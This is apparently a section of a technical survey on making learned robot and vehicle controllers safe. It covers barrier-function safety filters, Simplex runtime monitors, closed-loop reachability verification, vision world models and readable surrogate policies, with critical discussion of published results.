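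Sometimes no available command meets the filter's safety conditions. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens when those conditions conflict with motor limits, and gives tests that rule it out for some systems. A filter can also keep a robot safe but stop it from reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how filters create new resting points and endless loops. For example, if the goal is directly behind a pillar, the smallest change that makes "drive forward" safe may be to stop, and the robot then stays at the pillar forever.

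### Simplex

The Simplex architecture pairs a new, complex controller with a simple, trusted one, and it works with many kinds of envelope. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. The new controller normally runs the system, but a monitor switches to the trusted one when the system gets close to danger. The monitor can switch back once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. A VeriPhy monitor with its fallback works in much the same way, except that it replaces individual decisions.

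The monitor has to act while the trusted controller can still rescue the robot. Engineers therefore need to know the region of attraction, the set of states from which that controller is certain to bring the robot back. If they can certify only part of it, the monitor takes over earlier than it needs to. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge the usable region by keeping several trusted controllers ready and calculating their safe regions for the current conditions. They tested this on equations, in the Gazebo simulator and on a physical wheeled robot that followed a path under a controller trained by imitation. The robot stayed safe even when they introduced faults.

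A trusted controller doesn't help if it fails at the same time as the network. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists sensors, power supplies and processors among the components the two may share. If the network and the monitor rely on the same distance sensor and it reads 2 m too long, the network keeps driving when it should stop, and the monitor doesn't intervene.

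### Filters on learned robot arms

VerSAILLE verifies small networks in advance, but vision-language-action models are far too large for this. The highway networks had at most 512 neurons, while these models have billions of parameters. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore recommends enforcement during operation, and researchers have begun to put barrier filters on robot arms.

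*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called AEGIS for π0.5, a vision-language-action model. A separate vision-language model identifies the obstacle in the scene most likely to get in the way. A detector locates it, depth cameras measure it, and the program fits an ellipsoid around it. Another ellipsoid surrounds the gripper, and the barrier function is the gap between the two. Correcting a command takes about a third of a millisecond.

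Across 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the task, the filter raised π0.5's collision avoidance rate from 18.7% to 77.9% when the arm could shift its gripper but not turn it, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it could do both. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't touch the obstacle if the system has picked out the right object and the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Most of the remaining collisions happened because these assumptions failed, and some involved parts of the arm that the filter didn't guard. They also ran the filter on a real Franka arm, but show those results in a video without collision counts.

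*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends the protection to the wrist and forearm and tracks obstacles as they move. In simulation, the collision rate fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. Agarwal and Raghunathan call this protection empirical because the camera only estimates where the hazard is and the filter's model of the arm is approximate. When no command satisfies the filter, which is when a fallback would matter most, the program carries out the network's original command.

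### What caution costs

An envelope based on the worst case can make a robot slow or overly cautious. In the highway example, if a driver leaves a 64 m gap in heavy traffic, other cars will move into it. The measured performance losses are smaller than this suggests, at least in simulation. In ordinary traffic, the highway monitor reduced the reward by about 5%, and the shield did not reduce it. AEGIS raised the share of tasks completed from 50.9% to 68.1% in the setting without turning, because an arm that knocks things over often fails its task.

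The effect on task completion depends on how well the network handles corrections. When AEGIS steers the arm away from an obstacle, the arm can end up in positions that are rare in the training data, such as unusually high ones, and the network may then behave erratically. On the longest tasks, with turning allowed, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, reduced this problem by changing the demonstrations. People showed the robot curved paths and paths offset to the left or right, instead of repeating the same direct path, and kept the total number of demonstrations the same. On a real Franka arm with obstacles in the way, the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 0% for the ordinary policies to up to 90%. For reinforcement learning, Mitsch proposes adding the safety margin from the ModelPlex formula to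 the reward, so that the network learns to stay inside the envelope and the monitor rarely has to intervene.

Better training does not help a robot that has no safe fallback. A car or a wheeled robot can usually brake, but a humanoid can't freeze halfway through a step, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. Even on the highway, the fallback for a car in front is to brake and the fallback for a car behind is to accelerate, so a driver between two cars may have no action that satisfies both. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that a fallback can undo a bad decision only if the decision has had no permanent physical effect, so the monitor has to catch it before it reaches the motors.

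Prebet and colleagues see this as a reason to verify networks in advance, since a network that never leaves the envelope needs no separate emergency controller to fall back on while it is running. However, an envelope is possible only if every state inside it has some safe action, and proving that still requires finding one for each state.

### Harm without a formula

Many harms are harder to define than a collision. A household robot shouldn't tear a shirt, spill a drink or frighten a child, and nobody has an equation for these harms. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) says the main downside of shielding is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. In the talk, Könighofer likewise says formal methods are great for learned systems "if you have a nice model".

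One response is to learn the barrier function as well. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) did this for a robot arm handling a bag that spills when the arm lifts it. Without a filter, a test sequence of commands spilled the bag every time. The learned filter removed unsafe movements from a policy that works from camera images, mostly without interfering with the task. For a harm like this, a learned filter may be the best protection available. But engineers can't read the filter, so they have to judge it by testing, as they would the policy itself.

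AEGIS keeps the readable formula and uses learned models only to supply its inputs. An engineer can check the rule that keeps the two ellipsoids apart and see which assumptions its proof needs. But the rule protects only the object that the vision-language model identifies, so the arm can hit a glass while the filter correctly enforces the rule for a milk carton.

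## Proofs that include the neural network, and the problem of modelling sensors

A control envelope works without any description of the network. Engineers can also include the network's formula in the model and prove properties of the whole control loop. But the network's commands depend on its sensor readings, so engineers need to model what the sensors will read in every state. This model is easy to write for a single distance reading, but nobody can write the equations for a camera.

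### Following a set of states around the loop

Closed-loop reachability doesn't need an envelope that somebody has already proved, whereas VerSAILLE relies on one and checks a network one decision at a time. The verifier starts with a set of states, such as every position between 2 and 3 m, and bounds the commands that the network could give from anywhere in that set. It then applies the plant's equations to all those states and commands, which gives a set containing every state the robot could be in at its next decision. The verifier repeats these steps from the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the robot is safe for the number of decisions checked.

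The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing each set exactly is intractable when the plant is nonlinear and the controller is a neural network. Verifiers instead compute a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. This keeps the proof sound, but each round starts from a set that is already too large, so the excess tends to grow.

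The toy car, whose position *p* must stay above zero, shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose its network sets the velocity to −*p* every half second. Each decision halves the distance to zero, so a car that starts between 2 and 3 m is between 1 and 1.5 m half a second later, and it never reaches zero. A crude verifier keeps only two separate ranges, 2 to 3 m for the position and −3 to −2 m/s for the velocity. It must therefore include a car that starts at 2 m and moves at −3 m/s, a combination the network never produces. This puts the next position between 0.5 and 2 m, and the one after that between −0.5 and 1.75 m. Because the second range extends below zero, the proof fails at the second decision, even though the car is always safe.

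Splitting the starting range into ten pieces extends the proof only from one decision to three, because each computed set is still one and a half times as wide as the last.

A better verifier keeps track of how the command depends on the state. If it records the velocity as −*p*, the next position is *p* − ½*p*, and the sets are exact. Real networks aren't linear, but many consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If a unit's input is always positive or always negative, its graph is a straight line. If the input could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the verifier has to enclose the bend at zero between two straight lines, and the upper one is as much as 0.5 above the true output. These errors add up over the network's units and then over the rounds.

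In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared plain ranges with linear bounds on four simulated tasks. The verifier's estimate of the safety margin was 1.8 to 53 times wider with plain ranges than with linear bounds. On a pendulum, plain ranges certified none of the starting states in 400 seconds, even after tens of thousands of attempts on smaller and smaller pieces. A tighter kind of linear bound took 53 to 70 times as long. This growth in error causes the limit of a few seconds that Mitsch gave as a reason for preferring envelopes.

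### Building a finite map first

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) uses a different method for a robot that steers by LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in many directions. The method builds a discrete abstraction, which is a model with finitely many states, and searches that model.

They first divide the floor into regions within which each laser beam always hits the same straight wall, so that every reading is a linear function of the robot's position. A solver then works out which regions the robot can move between. It guesses which of the network's ReLUs pass their input on and which output zero, then checks whether any position in the region could produce that pattern. If none could, it extracts a short reason that also rules out many other patterns. Checking every pattern separately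 would be infeasible, since 100 ReLUs have about 10³⁰ patterns.

A simulation relation links the result to the robot, so the result is sound. An ordinary search then finds starting regions from which no run of any length hits an obstacle. Closed-loop reachability, by contrast, usually covers only the decisions the verifier has worked through.

The method assumes that the obstacles have straight edges, the robot moves on a plane according to linear equations, the network contains only ReLUs, and the scanner makes no errors and never turns. If the scanner turned, the distance along a beam would depend on the cosine of the beam's angle to the wall and would no longer be linear. A drone can keep its heading fixed as it moves, but a car has to turn to change direction. Sun and colleagues demonstrated the method in numerical simulations.

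### The racing car

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, tested how well such proofs hold on real hardware, using a small racing car. The car drives around a square of hallways at up to about 2.4 m/s with a fixed throttle, and a neural network steers it using only a laser scan.

The plant model is a bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. It has four variables (two for position, plus speed and heading) and assumes that the car always travels in the direction it points. The scanner model uses trigonometry to calculate where each ray meets a wall, given the car's position and heading. It assumes that every wall is flat and reflects the laser back perfectly. The team trained the networks on these same equations, so the model and the simulation did not differ.

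The specification required a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the hallway to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one corner. The team used Verisig, a tool from the same university that rewrites a neural network as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden switches. The models of the car's motion and the scanner are already in that form, so an existing reachability program can analyze them together with the network.

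The proofs were slow. The team divided the 20 cm strip into pieces half a centimetre wide, or narrower when the proof failed. For one network with two layers of 128 neurons, the 40 pieces took an average of 6.4 hours each, or more than ten days of processor time in total, to verify seven seconds of driving.

Ivanov and colleagues put the network's share of this time at roughly 10%, though it was 17 to 20% for the larger networks. Most of the time went on the car's motion and the laser rays. If the verifier has only a range of possible positions for the car, a ray may hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow both possibilities. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays. Rays almost parallel to a wall are even harder to handle, because a small change in angle changes their length a lot. If a wall is half a metre to the side, turning a ray from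 80° to 81° away from the perpendicular lengthens it from 2.88 to 3.20 m. The same one-degree turn starting from the perpendicular lengthens it by less than a tenth of a millimetre.

The car's scanner has 1,081 rays. Verisig handled networks that used 21 of them. It almost finished one that used 41, but two of its 100 pieces were still running after 24 hours. It finished none that used 61.

### What happened when the car drove

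The team then tested the twelve networks that used 21 rays by having each one steer a car through a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. The networks had been trained with either DDPG or TD3, a more stable successor to DDPG. Each network made ten runs with most of the shiny surfaces covered and ten with nothing covered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is a lower standard than the 0.3 m clearance from the walls used in the proofs.

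| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, proof finished (6 networks) | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| DDPG, proof finished (4 networks) | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| DDPG, proof unfinished (2 networks) | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| All 12 | 109 of 120 | 72 of 120 |

With the surfaces covered, the ten networks with finished proofs were safe in 90 of 100 runs, and the two without were safe in 19 of 20. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the verification result is then "strongly correlated with safe performance", which is too strong if it means that finished proofs could be used to distinguish safe networks from unsafe ones. The results do show that the cars mostly drove as the model predicted in a hallway that resembled it. But verified networks crashed ten times, although the proofs rule out crashes in the model. The team traced the remaining crashes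 to scanner faults that covering the surfaces had not removed.

In the uncovered hallway, networks with finished proofs were safe in 64 of 100 runs, and those without were safe in 8 of 20. The training method could account for the whole difference, because both unfinished proofs were for DDPG networks. Among DDPG networks alone, those with finished proofs were safe in 35% of runs and those without in 40%.

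The samples are also very small. One of the two unverified networks was safe in eight runs out of ten and the other in none, so a third network could have led to a very different conclusion. The team also stopped the tool after ten hours on the narrowest pieces, and a network that the tool cannot verify may still be safe.

Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network is more sensitive to its inputs if its proof needs narrower pieces. The verified networks whose proofs worked with half-centimetre pieces were indeed safe in 52 of 70 uncovered runs, while those that needed narrower pieces were safe in 12 of 30. The difference may again be due to the training method, because six of the seven networks in the safer group were trained with TD3. The seventh, trained with DDPG, was safe in two of its ten runs.

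The main problem was the scanner model. More than 90% of the rays that came back properly were within 5 cm of its predictions. But when a shiny surface deflects a ray, the scanner reports that nothing is there, and the model doesn't include such readings. The team then deleted five random rays near the corner in the simulation. Four networks tested this way were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the real hallway, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of 10.

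An engineer can describe this fault in one sentence, and adding it to the model would have given much better warning than the original proofs did. But the team found it only by driving the car. They also failed to train a network that could tolerate it, so they had nothing to verify against the improved model.

### What the tools can do in 2026

The racing-car study is now six years old. The best record of progress since then is ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" in which developers run their tools on the same problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's results for neural-network controllers, covering four tools and twelve problems.

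The tools are now fast on small systems. All four tools proved within about three seconds that a car with a neural cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds when the car in front slows down. One tool, CORA, took 33 seconds to prove that a drone with twelve state variables reaches its target height and stays there. Another needed 58 minutes, and a third succeeded only after making the range of starting values a hundred times narrower in each dimension. No tool has solved a spacecraft-docking problem in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the target, although simulations suggest the controller is safe.

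None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or more than twelve inputs. The networks receive the plant's state directly, so the competition leaves out the sensor problem that made the racing car so hard to verify. Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same set of proved, disproved and unresolved cases as in 2025, and the main improvement was that one tool got faster.

Changing how a network is trained can help a proof more than using a better tool. One of the competition's problems, in which a simulated robot has to drive around an obstacle, comes with two networks of the same size. The developers trained the first conventionally and the second on whole sets of states at a time, so that small uncertainties would have less effect on its commands. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

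The competition also shows how much a result can depend on details of the model. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its permitted range within half a second. The fourth, immrax, found a run in which the pendulum arrives too late. These results don't conflict, because immrax analysed a different model. In the problem as stated, the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, but immrax can only handle networks that update continuously. Without knowing this, a reader would think that one of the tools was faulty.

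### Verifying single photographs

The model of the racing car's scanner left out reflections. A camera's images depend on too many features of the surroundings for anyone to write a similar model, and vision networks also have far more inputs than the 21 in the racing car's network.

One response is to leave the robot's surroundings out of the proof and prove something about individual photographs. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, tried this with a small wheeled robot on a track made of LEGO road plates. They took 385 photographs and trained a network to find the middle of the track in each. To make the network easier to verify, they kept it to 234,136 parameters and shrank the images to 112 by 112 grey pixels. They wanted to prove that a tiny change to a photograph's pixels could change the network's answer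 only slightly.

Most of the tools Bukhari and colleagues tried couldn't process the network or gave no conclusion. One produced bounds that were too wide to use. If each pixel could change by 0.001 on the normalised scale, the tool could only establish that the horizontal position was between 9 and 107 on an image 112 pixels wide. With changes of 0.01, the bounds covered the full width of the image. Bukhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. The network may be sensitive, but bounds this wide could equally come from the tool's overestimation, as with the toy car.

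Even tight bounds would have covered only the neighbourhood of photographs the team already had. Bukhari and colleagues acknowledge "the lack of real guarantees for unseen data". When the robot moves forward a few centimetres, most pixels near an edge change by far more than 0.001, so the next image is outside the neighbourhood.

### Stating what the vision network has to get right

Many robots use a neural network to estimate something, such as a distance, from a camera image, and a simple hand-written controller to act on the estimate. Engineers can leave the network out of the proof and work out how accurate its estimates must be.

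Suppose the warehouse robot estimates its distance from the wall with a camera. If the estimate is never more than 10 cm too long when the wall is within 2 m, raising the braking limit from 1.31 to 1.41 m keeps the robot safe at 2 m/s. Beyond 2 m, even large errors are safe because the robot has time to look again. This kind of condition is called a perception contract, and it limits the error in each state to what the safety proof allows. In 2022, Chiao Hsieh, Sayan Mitra and colleagues used an approach of this kind to verify controllers, replacing the vision system with a simple approximation.

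A person can read a contract, and engineers can test it by counting how often the network satisfies it on photographs taken at known distances. They can't tell from that count how the network will do on kinds of images that aren't among the photographs. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also argues that existing formal models of perception either miss some of the variation in real images or are too hard to verify in a closed loop.

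A program can also work out the loosest possible contract. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it from a camera image. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and never turn more than 35° from it.

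They divide both quantities into ranges. In the simplest version, the aircraft is left of centre, central or right of centre, and pointing left, straight ahead or right. The program starts with the controller and the aircraft's motion, and lets the vision network give any estimate. Like the program that computes a shield, it works backwards from the unsafe states, but it removes estimates rather than actions that would lead there. The result is the weakest assumption, which allows exactly the sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe.

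The resulting rules allow harmless errors in the estimates. For example, if the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, it has to turn left. Of the nine possible estimates, the rule for this state accepts exactly the three that make the controller turn left. One of them wrongly places the aircraft in the middle of the taxiway. An engineer who tested TaxiNet only for accuracy would count that estimate as a mistake, even though the controller still turns the aircraft left.

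The simplest assumption has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and the aircraft's motion. When the team divided the distance from the centre line into 101 ranges instead of 3, the assumption had 301 states and the model had 92,709. The calculation took 82 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues call the assumptions small and understandable, but they measured only their size. The experiments with temporal logic are a reason to test whether people understand the assumptions.

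The assumptions apply to any vision network, so they don't describe images. The remaining difficulty is showing that TaxiNet meets them, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a proof infeasible. They suggest using the assumptions to test the network, or to check its estimates while the aircraft is moving. The aircraft's true position isn't known during operation, so this check has to rely on the sequence of estimates alone, which makes it stricter than necessary.

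### Turning test images into probabilities

To find out how often such a check would fail, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a probabilistic abstraction from their earlier work. They ran the network on 11,108 images from an industrial partner and counted how often it gave each estimate for each true state. The resulting table of probabilities replaces the camera and the network in the model. A probabilistic model checker can then calculate the chance of any event over a run of a given length.

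The chance that the estimates would break the assumption at some point approached 100% as the runs got longer, with both a less accurate and a more accurate version of the network. The aircraft will therefore eventually need a safe fallback, although breaking the assumption doesn't necessarily mean leaving the taxiway.

The table is easy to read and accounts for the network's mistakes. It relies on two assumptions about future images. One is that each kind of mistake will be as common in service as it was among the 11,108 images. This is harder to support when the states are divided more finely, because each state then has fewer images. If the images were spread evenly, there would be about 1,200 for each of the nine states in the simplest version, but only 37 for each of the 303 states in the finest.

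The other assumption is that each estimate is drawn from the table independently of the earlier ones. Suppose the network misreads one image in a hundred, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after three misreadings in a row. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it misreads any given three consecutive images is one in a million. But successive images look almost the same. If a patch of glare causes the first mistake, it will probably cause the next two as well, and the chance of all three is then closer to one in a hundred.

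### Replacing the camera with a network that draws images

Contracts and probability tables work only if the vision network produces an estimate that a person can interpret, but some networks turn the image directly into a command. To include such a network in a proof, researchers train a second network to generate the image the camera would see in each state. The whole chain from state to image to command then consists of formulas, so a verifier can compute its reachable sets.

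The first versions used generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which learn to produce realistic images. A GAN takes in the state and a few random numbers, which vary the image. Nobody knows what each number stands for, so when a proof covers a certain range of these numbers, engineers can't say which conditions it covers. The extra variation also makes the reachable sets larger.

Geng and colleagues removed the random numbers, so their "deterministic world model" draws exactly one image for each state. In training, they penalised the model for differences between its image and the true one, and for differences between the commands that the controller gives for the two images. On one task, in which a car has to get up a hill, the second penalty cut the average error in the commands from 0.248 to 0.018.

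They compared their model with a GAN on four tasks, using images of 96 by 96 pixels. On all four, simulated runs with their model stayed closer to runs with the original images than the GAN's did. With the same verifier, the GAN's reachable sets were between 2 and 637 times as large. In at most ten or fifteen minutes of computing, the method certified a large part of the starting states on some tasks, but it left more than half undecided in a braking task. Each proof covers only 20 decisions, which is 0.4 seconds for a cart balancing a pole and 2 seconds for the braking car. For larger sets of starting states, the images and the network caused over 80% of the excess in the reachable sets, and the plant's equations caused the rest.

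When Geng and colleagues made the penalty on commands very large, the images became poor but the runs still matched, because the drawing network had learned to suit that controller instead of imitating the camera. Retraining the controller could therefore make the drawing network unreliable.

A proof about drawn images does not by itself apply to photographs. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Geng and colleagues extended their proof to the real camera with conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a bound on the next one. For example, engineers could pick 99 random starting states and run the system twice from each, once with the real camera and once with the drawing network. They would measure how far each pair of runs drifts apart and sort the results from smallest to largest. With a probability of at least 95%, the next pair will drift no further apart than the 95th in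 the list. Widening the reachable sets by that amount gives a guarantee for the real system, as long as the next run comes from the same mixture of conditions as the first 99.

The revised paper, now called *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, leaves this step to future work and says that its certificates hold only for the system with images drawn by the model. In three of the four tasks, the "real camera" images come from a simulator. Because the model draws only one image per state, it cannot represent the same aisle in both the morning and the evening.

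### Conditions that an engineer can name

Akinwande and colleagues bring the variation back in a form people can interpret. Their drawing network takes in the state and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, each with a stated range. A proof then covers every image the network can draw under those conditions. They trained it on simulated images labelled with the conditions that produced them. It has 29,000 to 231,000 parameters, depending on the task, and reproduced unseen simulated images more faithfully than GANs up to 130 times its size.

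Their main test is a car that must stop for an obstacle, using 32 by 32 pixel camera images and making 20 decisions a second. They divided the starting states, with distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, into 10,000 cells. To limit the growth in error, the verifier follows the reachable sets forward from the start for part of the run, then works backwards from the collision for the rest.

| Images in the model | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | Computing time |
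|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, drawn by an earlier GAN | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Colour, drawn by the new network | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

The best earlier method left 38% of the grey cells undecided, and nobody had published results for the colour version at this decision rate. Not all of the crashes are the controller's fault. The car can brake at up to 7.93 m/s², and by the usual formula no controller could stop it in time from about 32% of the starting states.

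The complete result in the first row is for the less realistic images. The GAN's grey images scored 0.449 for structural similarity to the simulated camera's images, where identical images score 1. The new network's colour images scored 0.823, but the proof for them is unfinished. Akinwande and colleagues also had to replace the vision network in the colour version with a simpler one, which raised the average error in estimated distances from 17 cm to 38 cm. In about ten hours of computing, the verifier could prove only 10 cells safe with the original network, compared with 120 with the replacement.

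Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees are for the drawn images, and that no formal result connects these to a camera. All of their images, including the test images, came from a simulator. Their work does make it easier for engineers to see how the drawn images could differ from a camera's. The proof gives the range of lighting as two numbers, which someone can compare with light meter readings in the warehouse. The list of conditions is short enough for an engineer to notice that it doesn't include reflections.

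## Readable stand-ins for a learned policy

Proving something about a neural network doesn't make the network easier to read. Engineers can fit a surrogate policy, a readable controller that imitates the network, such as a decision tree, a short program or a single formula. For the warehouse robot, they would hope to find a rule like "if the wall is closer than 1.5 m, brake; otherwise, accelerate".

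### Fitting a decision tree with VIPER

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, with an action at the end of each branch. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that fits a decision tree to a trained network.

The obvious method is to record the network's decisions and fit a tree to the recording. This works badly, because a small mistake by the tree can take the robot to a state that the network would never have reached, and the recording contains no example of what to do there. VIPER therefore lets the tree control the system and adds the states it gets into:

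1. Run the network many times and record each state with the action the network took.
2. Give each recorded state a weight that reflects how much a wrong action there could cost.
3. Draw a sample in which states with larger weights appear more often, and fit a tree to it with a standard algorithm.
4. Run the new tree and record the states it reaches, labelling each with the action the network would have taken.
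5. Add these to the earlier records and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The weight of a state *s* is

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

Here *V*(*s*) is the total reward the network would collect from that state onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if it took action *a* once and then followed its usual policy. When the warehouse robot is 10 m from the wall, a tenth of a second of wrong acceleration barely reduces the total reward, so the weight is close to zero. At the 1.31 m limit, the same mistake can make a crash unavoidable, so the weight is large.

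Bastani and colleagues constructed an example to show why counting mistakes is a bad way to judge a policy. In one version, the highest possible score is 300. One policy matches the best policy in 99 of its 100 decisions but scores 0, because its single mistake is to miss the turn that leads to the reward. Another policy goes the opposite way from the start and matches the best policy in only 1 of 100 decisions, but it finds a different reward and scores more than 299.

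VIPER was tested on four simulated tasks. In the table, a node is either a question or, at the end of a branch, an action.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score | Proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far five sample states can change before the action does |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | It never loses, after a repair |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps, in a simplified model |
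| Running, with a simulated two-legged robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

The weights made the trees much smaller. Without them, a tree needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score at Atari Pong. The trees were also much quicker to analyse than networks. Analysing the tree took less than three seconds for each of the five sample states. With a network trained for the same game, a leading verifier took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the states, and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

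These trees may still be hard for a person to read. The 769-node tree has 384 questions and 385 endings. Following a single decision takes at most 16 questions, but an engineer who wants to know everything the tree might do has to consider all the endings together. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this criticism of VIPER's deeper trees, which it says fail Lipton's test of simulatability. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) says that VIPER doesn't find the best trade-off between size and performance. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, people judged rules no more accurately when they saw them as trees.

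The tree also needs inputs that an engineer can understand. A test on a single pixel would tell an engineer very little. The Atari network worked from images, but its tree used seven numbers extracted from them, such as the ball's position and speed. If a robot works from a camera, a readable tree needs another program to turn the images into quantities like distance, and that program may well be a neural network.

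### Programs and formulas

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, search for a short program instead of a tree. An engineer first writes a "sketch" that fixes the program's general form. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed "if" statements that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller calculates its command from the current error, the sum of recent errors and how fast the error is changing.

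The search starts with a program that roughly imitates a trained network. It tries similar programs, tunes their numbers to match the network more closely, and stops when the car's score no longer improves. Like VIPER, it keeps adding situations that the program itself gets into to the examples it uses for matching. Without that step, the search reached its 12-hour limit without finding a program that could complete a lap.

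One resulting program, which controls acceleration, is a few lines long and uses only 2 of the car's 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the sensor's scale when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. An engineer can see at once that a bend ahead has no direct effect on the car's acceleration, which would be very hard to learn from a network's parameters.

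Making the policy readable slowed the car. On the easier of two tracks, the programs took 61.6 seconds a lap and the network took 54.3. On the harder one, they took 158.9 seconds, 45% longer than the network's 109.7. Verma and colleagues proved that nearly steady engine readings produce only limited changes in acceleration, and that the commands stay within fixed bounds. Neither result shows that the car stays on the track. Proving that would also require a model of the car.

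The programs also completed all four tracks they had not seen in training, while the networks crashed on every one. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs did well because they drove slowly, which would make the result weaker evidence that readable policies cope better with new conditions. They halved the reward for speed and trained new networks. Of 30 networks trained on the easier track, 13 learned to complete it. Of those 13, 10 completed one of the two new tracks paired with it and 9 completed the other. Of 15 trained on the harder track, 4 learned it, and all 4 completed both of its paired tracks. So a network can get much of the same benefit from cautious driving, although most of the cautious networks never learned their training track.

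Formulas can be shorter still. Cyranka, Church and Lessard, in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, examined a published formula for swinging a pendulum up and balancing it:

$$a=-7.08\sin\theta-\frac{13.39\sin\theta+3.12\,\omega}{\cos\theta}+0.27.$$

A formula computes the motor command *a* from the angle from upright, θ, and the speed of rotation, ω. In the simulator used for training, the formula scored −150 on average and a deep network scored −149, where zero is the best possible score.

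Cyranka and colleagues then changed how the simulator calculates each small step. The old and new methods approximate the same equations of motion, but under the new one the formula's average fell to −703, while the network's was −138. They also proved that under the new method, the formula can keep the pendulum swinging forever without balancing it. The formula's division by cos θ, which is zero when the pendulum is horizontal, doesn't fully explain the problem, because their own formulas without any division had similar trouble. A person who can read such a formula may still be unable to predict what it will do in a closed loop.

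Cyranka and colleagues also found starting states from which the deep networks did badly. They suggest that controllers with more parameters are more robust, but two simple tasks are weak evidence for a general rule. Their results do show that a surrogate can match a network's average score without being as robust.

### Which controller the proof describes

One way a company can use a surrogate is to install it in the robot in place of the network, which then serves only as a training aid. Any proof about the surrogate's decisions then applies to the controller that runs, regardless of how closely the surrogate matches the network. The company still needs evidence about the brakes and the floor, and the robot may perform worse. For instance, the running robot's tree scored 4% less than its network, and the racing programs were up to 45% slower.

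The company can also keep running the network and use the surrogate to explain or certify it, but then the proof describes a controller that isn't running. This can be misleading, as Bastani and colleagues' work on simplified Pong shows. Their verifier found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the surrogate tree may move the paddle back and forth and miss. They repaired the tree by adding one question at the top, and then proved that it never loses. The network didn't have this fault, so the counterexample didn't apply to it. The proof doesn't apply to the network either, and they say they have no way of knowing whether it has other faults.

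To transfer a proof from the surrogate to the network, engineers need a bound on how the two can disagree. The figure they usually have is an agreement rate. Suppose a tree agrees with the warehouse robot's network on 99% of decisions, and the robot makes ten decisions a second. If disagreements were independent, the chance of having none in 200 decisions, or 20 seconds, would be

$$0.99^{200}\approx 13\%.$$

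To raise that chance to 95%, the tree would have to match the network on about 99.97% of decisions.

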